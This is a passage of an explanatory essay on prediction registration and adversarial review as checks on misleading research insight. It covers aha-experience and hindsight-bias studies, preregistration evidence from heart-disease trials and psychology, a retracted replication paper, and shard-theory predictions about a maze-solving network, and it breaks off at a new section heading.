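# Prediction registration and adversarial review as checks on felt research insight

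## Why a feeling of insight needs an outside check

Prediction registration and adversarial review test an idea before people rely on it. In prediction registration, someone who holds the idea records what they expect to happen, with probabilities where possible, before anyone knows the result. In adversarial review, someone looks for flaws in the idea, either because that is their task or because they believe it is wrong. Researchers in medicine, psychology and consciousness science use versions of both, as do some in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of the work in alignment is conceptual, and outcomes are hard to measure.

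A researcher who has been stuck on a problem may suddenly see it in a new way that seems to resolve the confusion. This experience, called felt insight, needs an outside check because people can have it whether or not the new view is correct. False clarity is felt insight attached to an idea that is wrong, empty or too vague to test. In conceptual work, the idea is often a framing, which is a set of concepts for describing a problem. For example, "agents are made of shards" describes an agent as a bundle of small, situation-specific drives rather than a pursuer of one goal. A framing is harder to check than a calculation because a bad one may contain no false statements and still lead to years of unproductive questions.

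### What the "aha" is worth

On short puzzles, a feeling of insight is a decent guide to whether an answer is correct. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with verbal, visual and mixed puzzles. In one verbal puzzle, people saw "crab", "pine" and "sauce" and had to find a word that goes with all three ("apple"). They had 15 or 16 seconds to press a button when they thought they had the answer. They then gave the answer and reported whether it had come suddenly or through step-by-step thinking. On the verbal puzzles, 94 percent of the sudden answers were correct, against 78 percent of the worked-out ones. On the visual puzzles, the figures were 78 and 42 percent, according to Otto's article for Drexel University, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*.

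That verbal experiment had only 38 participants, according to Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?*, but *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* found a similar pattern in about 430 people. On the same type of word puzzle, sudden "aha" answers were right 63 percent of the time and analytic answers 38 percent. On a harder word task, sudden answers were right twice as often as analytic ones, 38 percent compared with 19 percent, but most were still wrong.

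Laboratory results may overstate how far researchers can trust a feeling of insight, despite the subtitle of Danek and Salvi's *Moment of truth* (2020), "why Aha! Experiences are correct". Salvi and her co-authors think that a sudden answer arrives whole or not at all, while a person reasoning step by step can run out of time and guess. Many of the wrong analytic answers did come in the last five seconds. Some of insight's advantage may therefore come from other solvers guessing under a deadline, which matters little to someone who has months. Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues, in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, point out that psychologists designed many "insight problems" so that a correct solution would bring on an "aha", which builds part of the correlation into the materials. Webb and colleagues also doubt that the result carries over from laboratory puzzles to political, philosophical or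 religious insights.

The same reply describes an experiment in which the feeling of insight had no connection to the evidence. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people true and false general-knowledge statements. In some statements, they first had to unscramble a word, such as "kgraaoosn" in a claim that kangaroos keep growing until they die. Unscrambling "kangaroos" is no evidence about how kangaroos grow. Yet people rated statements as truer after solving the anagram, even when the statements were false, and more so when they reported an "aha" (d = 0.63, a difference measured in standard deviations). The team had preregistered the experiment, so it could not have picked its hypothesis after seeing the data.

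In a follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested beliefs that nobody can look up, rather than facts. They wrote 15 claims, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", and scrambled the last word of each. Participants tried to solve the anagram, rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and then reported whether they had felt an "aha". The first experiment recruited 3,000 people in two batches of 1,500, with the second batch as a replication, and the analysis included 2,489 of them. A second experiment recruited 1,564 people and added a condition in which participants solved the anagram on its own and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim.

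| Condition | Mean truth rating with "aha" | Without "aha" | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, first batch | 7.21 | 6.35 | 0.23 |
| Experiment 1, second batch | 7.34 | 6.52 | 0.25 |
| Experiment 2, anagram inside the claim | 7.54 | 6.60 | 0.23 |
| Experiment 2, claim ten seconds later | 6.20 | 6.02 | 0.03 |

These are small effects, less than one point on a twelve-point scale. The second experiment also lost more than half its recruits before analysis (676 remained), and people reported their "aha" after rating the claim, so a claim that already seemed true might have prompted the report. The researchers think the delay condition makes that unlikely, because the questions came in the same order there and the effect disappeared. But the participants who waited had not yet seen the claim, so the experiment did not test whether people who feel an "aha" about an idea judge it better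 after a delay.

How much this matters for research depends on the kind of problem. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries in which 45 physicists and 53 professional writers recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks and rated it on a seven-point scale. The participants rated the same ideas again six months later. Ratings of "aha" ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 among the writers but rose from 3.98 to 4.45 among the physicists. Ratings of ordinary ideas rose slightly in both groups.

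The team then gave 100 people two tasks: word puzzles with one right answer, and the open-ended task of inventing unusual uses for a brick, a tin can or a cardboard box. On the puzzles, the strength of the "aha" accounted for about 35 percent of the variance in whether a person's answers were right. On the open-ended task, it accounted for about 3 percent of the variance in how creative independent judges found the ideas. It was much more strongly related to how creative participants thought their own ideas were. The team calls this gap a "glow".

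The physicists' results don't establish that a feeling of insight is reliable in science, because the physicists graded themselves. McGuinness and colleagues also name formulating a new theory as an open-ended problem that a physicist might face, and proposing a framing looks more like that than like finding the word "apple".

### Overrated explanations and remembered foresight

People are poor judges of how well they understand something. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. On his account, understanding is the ability to say what would have happened had things been different. The sense of understanding is a feeling, and one of its uses is to signal when to stop looking for more information. When the feeling is wrong, people stop looking too early.

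The main evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, which Ylikoski describes. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale for how well one knows how something works, and rated themselves on a long list of devices and systems. They then wrote detailed explanations of how some of these work and rated their initial knowledge again. They gave another rating after answering diagnostic questions that experts consider central, and a last one after reading a short expert explanation. The ratings dropped strongly over these steps, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. This effect, called the illusion of explanatory depth, is not just general overconfidence, because people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories quite well. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise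 describe adults as recognising the illusion by giving an explanation.

Keil offers several causes, and some of them fit conceptual research well. A person who grasps what a part does at a high level, with a rush of insight, may assume they also understand the mechanisms underneath. Explanations also have no obvious end point, so it is hard to test one's own against a complete one. Ylikoski suggests, as a hypothesis, that this is harder for scientists than for Keil's participants, because scientists have no expert answer to compare with at the end. The experiments themselves were on ordinary people. Anyone can still check whether they have an explanation by trying to write it out in full.

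Learning a result also distorts memory. People tend to believe they would have predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups did the same after reading the passage with an added last sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one.

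Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who did not know the outcome. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which reasons they considered important. Students who thought the British had won considered it important that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkhas had won considered this fairly irrelevant.

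In Fischhoff's second experiment, students who knew an outcome were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they overestimated what they would have known. A researcher who looks at a new result and thinks "my framing predicted that" is in the same position. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2021 replication of this experiment with 890 people (d = 0.60), and two attempts from 2024 and 2025 that it counts as failures.

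### Why alignment research is exposed

These errors are not unique to AI alignment, but they can last longer there. A drug that does nothing will eventually fail a trial, and researchers who run experiments on existing AI models also get results. But a good part of alignment research is deconfusion, which aims to replace muddled concepts with ones that allow clear questions. Researchers ask, for example, what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. A wrong framing of such a question may go untested by experiment for years, and the field has no agreed method for deciding when a concept has become clear. Supporters of this work have also given several different accounts of how clearer concepts would lead to safer systems.

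The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of advanced AI, made deconfusion its stated focus in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Nate Soares, who wrote most of it, addressed readers who already felt that "becoming less confused is a sane way to approach AI alignment". He hoped to attract people who wanted to see those confusions attacked with software and experiments, "in a manner that yields theoretical satisfaction". Theoretical satisfaction can mean something stricter than a pleasant feeling, such as a proof, but a false insight also feels satisfying.

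At the same time, MIRI also decided to keep new results undisclosed by default, a decision its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentions in the same sentence as deconfusion. That policy may have had merits on other grounds, but it left fewer outsiders able to notice a mistake.

In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of predicting how much progress the institute would make that year in each of its research areas. This was an early example of prediction registration in the field, but it only checked the institute's sense of its own pace. A group can forecast its output accurately even if it has framed its research problem badly.

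Leaving a feeling of insight unchecked has some merit, at least for a while. In the diary data, physicists and writers reported more inspiration and self-confidence on days with an "aha", and a researcher who distrusted every such moment would probably abandon ideas that need years to mature. A new framing may also be too undeveloped to yield a sharp prediction, and demanding one could make the researcher give up on it. These are good reasons to let the person who had the idea pursue it, but weaker reasons to let it spread to other people, who adopt the confidence without having done the thinking.

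### The practices and the errors they target

Prediction registration is meant to counter hindsight bias. People write down and date what they expect, ideally with a probability, so that they don't later have to rely on memory, which may make their predictions seem more accurate than they were. The formal version in science is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date, before they see the data. This also guards against choosing whichever analysis makes the results look best. Preregistration has a longer track record, in medicine and psychology, than any other practice discussed here.

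Adversarial review is a remedy for the illusion of explanatory depth, among other problems. People stop examining their own idea once it feels complete, while a critic who doesn't share that feeling keeps asking how the next step works. Some organisations pay such critics or appoint a devil's advocate. Concept red-teaming is adversarial review of a definition, argument or framing rather than a finished system.

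Searching for counterexamples suits conceptual work because it needs no data. Someone proposes a definition or method, and others try to construct a case, real or imaginary, where it gives a plainly wrong answer. This catches the error of overgeneralising from the examples that prompted the insight.

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their main conclusion. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim that is a crux for both of them. The method is meant to catch arguments that go on for years over points that wouldn't change anyone's conclusion.

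In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a study together after agreeing on the test and on what each result would mean. The agreement makes it harder for each side to run only the experiments its own theory is likely to pass and to explain away the other side's results, as rival camps tend to do when they work separately.

### Measuring a prediction in bits

Writing a prediction down accomplishes little if everyone would have made the same one. What a test of a framing needs is a discriminating prediction, one to which the holders of rival framings give clearly different probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

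LR = P(result | framing A) / P(result | framing B)

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the result if framing A is right, divided by its probability if framing B is right. Multiplying the prior odds of A against B by this ratio gives the updated odds. Its base-2 logarithm, log₂(LR), measures the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds in favour of A, two bits quadruple them, and a negative number counts for B.

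In an invented example, two researchers disagree about why a chatbot flatters its users. Under framing A, it has a general tendency to please its users, while under framing B, it learned from its training text to flatter on particular topics. They agree to test it on a topic where that text contains no flattery. The researcher who holds A puts the probability of flattery at 80 percent, and the one who holds B puts it at 20 percent. If the chatbot flatters, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, or two bits of evidence for A, and an onlooker who gave A a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) should move to even odds. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, or two bits for B, and the onlooker should drop to about 6 percent.

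Suppose the holder of A had registered a safer prediction, that the chatbot will flatter users on everyday topics. A's holder gives this a 90 percent chance and B's holder 85 percent. A success then provides log₂(0.90/0.85), or about 0.08 bits, of evidence for A. Averaged over both possible results, and assuming A is right, the first test provides 1.2 bits and the safe one less than 0.02. Matching the first test would take about 75 independent safe predictions, though a list of 75 successes would look far more impressive.

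Hindsight bias can be measured with the same arithmetic. Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome multiplied its perceived odds by 1.96 on average, or almost one bit. If someone who holds A would have given the outcome a 50 percent chance beforehand, a shift of that size would make them remember giving it 66 percent. Since B gives the outcome 20 percent, the apparent evidence for A rises from 1.3 bits to 1.7 without any new observation.

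The researchers also have to agree beforehand on what each framing predicts. Otherwise, the holder of A can decide after a failure that A never implied flattery on the new topic, and the two bits of evidence for B disappear. If the holder of a framing cannot assign a probability to any result, there is no ratio to compute. That may just mean it is early if the framing is a few weeks old, but after several years false clarity becomes the more likely explanation.

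## Preregistration in medicine and psychology

In 1997, a US law became the first to require registration of clinical trials. More than 300 journals now offer to accept a study based on its plan alone. Researchers have compared registered studies with unregistered ones, which gives at least a rough idea of how much difference a written prediction makes.

### What a registration fixes

Researchers cannot edit a preregistration after filing it. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, looks for eight items in one: the research question, the direction of the hypothesis, the variables, how the researchers will measure them, the sample size, the procedure for collecting data, the rules for excluding data, and the statistical method. In a clinical trial, the most important entry is the primary outcome, the one measure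 by which the researchers will judge the treatment.

The plan is meant to prevent p-hacking and HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). In p-hacking, researchers try different outcomes, exclusions or analyses until a result is statistically significant. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. In HARKing, researchers present an explanation they thought of after seeing the results as their original prediction. People can do both without noticing, since hindsight bias makes the new explanation feel like the original prediction.

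P-hacking can make a significant result much weaker evidence. Suppose a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of being significant by luck if the drug is useless. The chance that a useless drug produces at least one significant outcome is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the researchers named one outcome in advance, and a drug that works would have an 80 percent chance of showing a significant effect on it, then a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, or four bits of evidence that the drug works. If they could choose among the ten afterwards, the ratio is at most 1/0.40 = 2.5, or 1.3 bits. A reader who sees only the published result cannot tell whether the outcome was chosen in advance.

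Preregistration leaves one problem alone, which is that journals may still turn down a study because its result is dull. A registered report deals with this by moving the journal's decision to before the results exist. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, describe the procedure:

1. The authors send the journal their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, before they collect the data.
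2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the authors revise it. This is the last point at which anyone can object to the design.
3. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence sensibly.
4. The authors run the study and submit the full paper. They may add analyses they hadn't planned but must label them as such.
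5. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow. They may not reopen the argument about the theory or methods.

Chambers edits registered reports at three journals, and when he and Tzavella wrote, none of those journals had rejected one at the last stage. Two psychology journals proposed the format in 2012, but Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace a prototype to the mid-1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. They compared registered and unregistered papers in that journal and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the prototype reduced questionable research practices.

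### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) analysed 55 large randomised trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, and each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Researchers had preregistered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 and all 25 of the later ones, using the public database ClinicalTrials.gov.

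Seventeen of the 30 early trials (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8 percent).

Kaplan and Irvin also checked what the later researchers could have reported if they had not had to commit to a primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, there was a significant benefit on another cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if researchers had still been free to choose which outcome to emphasize, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the early ones. This is better evidence for the role of registration than the drop alone, because it identifies how registration could have lowered the success rate and shows that 12 trials had another benefit to report.

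Tougher comparisons are a poor explanation for the drop in positive results, since 64 percent of the later trials tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60 percent of the early ones. Unpublished failures can't explain much either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But other changes could also have contributed. Medical care for heart patients kept improving, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show an extra benefit. The NHLBI also took a more direct part in running the later trials, and reporting standards tightened. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

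Their list of trials shows a further difference that they do not discuss. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 early trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, rather than illness or death. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing heart attacks, so this difference could explain part of the drop. It can't explain most of the drop, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit and only 1 of 21 later ones did. Registration probably explains a good part of the rest, but we can't tell how much from 55 trials and one change of date.

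### Registered reports and ordinary papers

In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they could find as of November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The result supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

A success rate of 96 percent is hard to believe in a field where many studies are too small to detect the effects they look for. But the gap between that rate and the rate in registered reports doesn't measure how much bias the format removes. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors may test riskier ideas when they know the journal will publish either way. The format may also attract researchers who were already careful. And about half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications,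 which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding.

Registered reports combine a written plan with a promise to publish. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tried to measure the effect of the plan alone. They took 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, that had earned a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistration. They paired each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They had predicted fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, and found neither. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, put the difference in positive results at about one percentage point. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and their authors had more often calculated the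 required sample size in advance.

Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, found fewer positive results in preregistered work, but both included registered reports.

| Comparison | Registered group | Positive results, unregistered | Positive results, registered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 96% | 44% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both formats | 66% | 48% |
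| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both formats | 79% | 64% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration only | About the same | About the same |

The four teams counted hypotheses in different ways, so the rows are only loosely comparable. One possible explanation is that the promise to publish lowers the share of successes and the plan has little effect. Another is that the plan does lower it, but journals and authors leave failures unpublished, so a comparison of published papers misses them. The heart trials favour the second explanation, since nearly all of them were published and the share of successes still fell. In psychology, nobody has separated the two explanations.

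The lower rate of positive results in registered reports could simply mean that the studies are worse. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a test of this by Courtney Soderberg and her colleagues. The centre promotes the format, and Soderberg had worked there. The team recruited 353 researchers to review 29 published registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and half covered similar topics in the same journal at around the same time.

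Each reviewer rated one paper of each kind, in random order. Reviewers read the introduction and methods of the paper's last study and rated it on eight criteria, then read the results and discussion and rated seven more, and then read the title and abstract and gave four overall ratings. Registered reports had the higher average on all 19 ratings. The differences were large for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but those for novelty were small enough to be due to chance. Chambers and Tzavella add that the results held among reviewers who said they were sceptical of the format or neutral about it.

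Only the order of reading was random. Nobody assigned studies to be registered reports, so better researchers may have chosen the format, or researchers may have saved it for their better ideas. Comparing papers by the same lead author addresses only the first possibility. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial of registered reports that could settle this. In *The Registered Revisions Project*, the Center for Open Science has begun randomised trials of a related policy, in which journals promise publication once they approve a plan for the extra work reviewers request. By the end of May 2025, the pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts, and 5 had reached a final decision, which shows that such a trial is feasible but not whether the policy works. Rothman (2026), in *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, still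 describes the evidence on registered reports in psychology as limited, though promising.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Preregistration constrains researchers only if they follow their plans, and many don't. Clayson and his team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity, a method that leaves researchers many choices in processing the data. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of the 92 (16 percent) kept to their plan in every detail. On average, the papers matched 60 percent of what the researchers had registered. Clayson's study was also a registered report, and his team departed from its plan too, but described how.

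*A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study in which 13 percent of clinical trials reported their outcomes exactly as registered. Most left out some registered outcomes and added new ones. The article also describes an analysis of survey experiments in the social sciences that compared published reports with the original plans and data. About 40 percent of the reports failed to mention at least one experimental condition, and about 70 percent failed to mention at least one outcome measure. The omitted measures had negative results more often than the reported ones, so the omissions were not random.

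Some departures from the plan are harmless. A planned test may not suit the data, or a machine may break. Clayson thinks many of the changes he found come from lack of time rather than dishonesty. But when authors don't disclose a change, readers have to compare the paper with the plan to find it, which few people do.

An author can also follow a vague plan exactly and still choose the analysis afterwards. Pick and colleagues cite work by Brodeur and colleagues on 15,992 published test statistics, which found that preregistered studies avoided p-hacking only when they included a specific analysis plan. A preregistration badge therefore gives little assurance unless the plan is detailed and someone else checks the paper against it.

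### A paper on rigour that failed its own test

*High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, seemed to support these practices. It reported that new findings replicated well when researchers used rigorous methods, including preregistration. The researchers wrote that the high replication rate "justifies confidence in rigor enhancing methods" and suggested that less rigorous procedures may have caused earlier failures to replicate. The 17 authors included Brian Nosek, a leading advocate of preregistration.

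Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer sent the journal a critique. An investigation of more than seven months followed, and the journal retracted the paper in 2024, according to a post on a statistics blog, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the authors had misstated the hypotheses that they designed the project to test, and had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the article said they had. The notice also lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" and incomplete reporting.

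This means the paper can't count as evidence that rigorous methods produce replicable findings, but it doesn't show that they fail to. A later paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, which succeeded for about half. That gives some idea of how surprising the original claim was, but these were ordinary published findings, so the result doesn't contradict a high replication rate under stricter methods.

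The case also shows how registration and adversarial review depend on each other. Experts in research reform, writing about preregistration, described an analysis as preregistered when it was not, and the journal's reviewers did not catch the error. It became known after two critics challenged the paper; if they hadn't, probably no one would have read the registration records. The notice could be precise about the error because investigators could compare the article with those records instead of relying on the authors' recollection of what they had planned.

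### Theories too loose to predict anything

All of this assumes that researchers have a prediction worth registering. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that in much of psychology they don't, and that preregistration cannot fix this. They reject the claims that it solves statistical problems such as the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive across a set of tests, which was 40 percent in the example of the ten outcomes) and that it nudges people to think harder about their theories, methods and analyses. They reply that a test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory, so improving the statistics does little for the theory if that link is weak. They also see little reason to think that registering a study will lead anyone to a better theory.

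In a hypothetical example, a psychologist believes that stress narrows attention. She registers the prediction that stressed people will remember fewer words from a list, but they remember more. Because of the registration, she can't claim to have predicted this, but she can still say that narrower attention helped them concentrate on the list. The result doesn't count against her theory, because the theory never implied one result over the other. If each result has a 50 percent chance under both her theory and its rival, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the study provides zero bits of evidence, however carefully she registered it.

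The reply is that trying to write the prediction exposes the looseness. On this view, she would have noticed before running the study that she couldn't say which way recall should go. Nosek and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, claim more modestly that preregistration separates planned from unplanned research and reduces unnoticed flexibility. An article on the website of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet defends preregistration against Szollosi and colleagues but grants that applied behavioural work is only as good as the theories it draws on.

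Some evidence supports the reply, but it is weak. Lakens (2025) presents a survey with 288 responses in which researchers named better planning as one of the main benefits of preregistration, and lack of time as the main barrier. But registration is supposed to check researchers' feelings about their own thinking, and the sense of having planned better is one of those feelings. The larger samples that van den Akker and colleagues found are stronger evidence that people plan more carefully, but they indicate better statistics rather than better theories.

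Registered reports provide the strongest evidence that writing down a prediction isn't enough to expose a vague theory. Chambers and Tzavella, who favour the format, acknowledge that many registered reports don't contain enough information to determine what the hypotheses were. Those predictions stayed vague even though reviewers examined them and the journal accepted them. The author or a critic must also insist on knowing which result would count against the theory.

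Szollosi and colleagues are therefore right that registration doesn't repair theories, but this is a weaker reason to abandon it than it may seem. A precise theory might allow only one comparison and so leave no room for p-hacking, but readers who see only the finished paper can't tell whether the theory required that comparison or the author chose it after seeing the data. Registration also helps where theory hardly matters, as in the heart disease trials whose success rate fell from 57 to 8 percent. Nobody needed a deep account of the disease to predict that a useful drug would prevent heart attacks. The objection is strongest for a new framing, because the people who hold it may not know what it implies. For them, the useful part of registration is the step Chambers and Tzavella recommend for registered reports, which is to find a point where competing theories predict different results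 and write down what each result would mean before running the study.

### Machine learning

Machine learning has tried the two-stage format on a small scale. In 2020 and 2021, reviewers for workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, judged proposals for experiments that researchers had not yet run.

Chambers and Tzavella offer editors a test of whether a field needs registered reports. They ask whether two equally sound studies of the same question would have the same chance of appearing in the best journals if only one had clear results. Machine learning would probably fail this test, since a new method that doesn't beat the old ones is hard to publish. But review of the plan typically delays the start of research by several months, and by then the models the researchers meant to study may be out of date. Registered reports also aren't designed for exploratory work, which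 makes up much of the field. Researchers can write a dated prediction with a probability attached in an afternoon, without a journal, but they then have no reviewers who might point out that it is too vague.

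## Predictions about a maze-solving network, written down in advance

In early 2023, Alex Turner and a small group of alignment researchers he was mentoring tried an informal version of preregistration on a theory of their own. They wanted to look inside a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. Each of them wrote down predictions during the project, partly "to reduce self-delusion from hindsight bias", as Turner put it. Shortly before publishing the results, he invited outsiders to predict them too. Nobody outside the team had to approve the questions first, and some turned out to be very hard to score.

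### Shard theory and a mouse

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, is a framing for how training shapes what an agent pursues. It holds that training produces several influences on behaviour, called shards, rather than one goal. Each shard is active mainly in situations like those in which the agent earned reward in the past. On the rival view, the agent has a single objective and plans towards it wherever it is. Alignment researchers call an objective that arises inside a trained network a mesa-objective.

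The team studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for earlier work on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. It receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs the next move for a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, its only reward came from reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5x5 squares. By the end of training, it reached the cheese nearly every time.

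Training therefore did little to separate "go to the cheese" from "go to the top right". If researchers put the cheese somewhere else, a mouse with a single objective should either always go for the cheese or always go for the corner. Shard theory predicts a mixture that depends on the maze. The difference can show only in mazes with a decision square, a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

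### What readers had to predict

Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* in 2023 under his username, TurnTrout. He described how the network was trained and asked readers to answer a long list of questions with probabilities. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his hunches, much as a journal does with a registered report.

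One question was whether the network has a "single mesa objective", several goals that depend on context, or something weirder than both. For another, readers estimated the chance that linear probes could recover the cheese's position with more than 70 percent accuracy from activations halfway through the network. Activations are the numbers a network's layers compute from an image, and linear probes are simple formulas fitted to them. A third question, about retargeting, was whether the team could easily send the mouse to "a range of maze destinations" in at least 75 percent of random mazes by editing no more than a given share of the activations by hand.

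Two of the commenters disagreed sharply about retargeting, and the labels in this table come from their answers to that question.

| Question | Sceptic | Optimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single mesa objective | 10% | 0.5% |
| Several contextual goals | 40% | "depends on your definition" |
| Something weirder | 50% | 99% |
| Probes recover the cheese's position | 60% | 70% |
| Retargeting with at most 0.01% of activations | 15% | 35% |
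| With at most 0.1% | 20% | 60% |
| With at most 1% | 22% | 80% |
| With at most 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Retargeting not possible | 75% | 7% |

The sceptic had discussed the results with the team but tried to answer without using that knowledge. They gave "something weirder" a high probability because, they said, their prior is "always against people finding the clean structure".

### Redirecting the mouse with one number

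Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reported that the mouse reached the cheese in 69 percent of the mazes with a decision square. It often went to the top-right region instead, even when it was only three squares from the cheese.

The team then edited the network without retraining it. They ran it on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, and took the difference between the activations at one layer. When they subtracted this difference as the mouse moved through the maze, it ignored the cheese most of the time.

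That layer has 32,768 activations in 128 channels. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. Turner guessed that moving the positive values would change where the mouse went. He set a single activation in the channel to a large positive value, and the mouse headed for the corresponding part of the maze. This worked reliably for targets in the upper right, but less so elsewhere. The project's most striking result has no registered prediction from Turner, because he was so eager to try the idea that he forgot to write one down first.

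Eleven channels tracked the cheese in this way. The team tested whether they carry only its position by replacing their activations with values from a different maze. The probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by 0.88 percent on average if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and by 1.26 percent if it wasn't. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. The difference for the cheese-tracking channels was in the expected direction, but Turner had expected a bigger one.

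The team also fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes, checked it on 2,000 more, and claimed that four factors influence whether the mouse goes for the cheese. One effect had the opposite sign from what they expected, as the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the top right. The team suspected an artefact, and a reader, Dan Braun, warned that when the variables in such a model are correlated, even the sign of an effect may mislead. Grietzer and Turner reran the analysis with this problem in mind in a follow-up the next month.

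| Influence | Coefficient in March 2023 | Verdict in April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top right | −2.79 | Strong evidence |
| Steps from fork to cheese | −1.08 | Strong evidence |
| Straight-line distance from fork to cheese | −0.62 | Weak evidence |
| Straight-line distance from fork to top right | +1.33 | Dropped |

A negative coefficient means a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese. The two measures of distance from the fork to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Grietzer and Turner acknowledged that the new analysis wasn't fully rigorous either, because their statistics consultant knew of no easy method that would be.

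### Scoring the retargeting question

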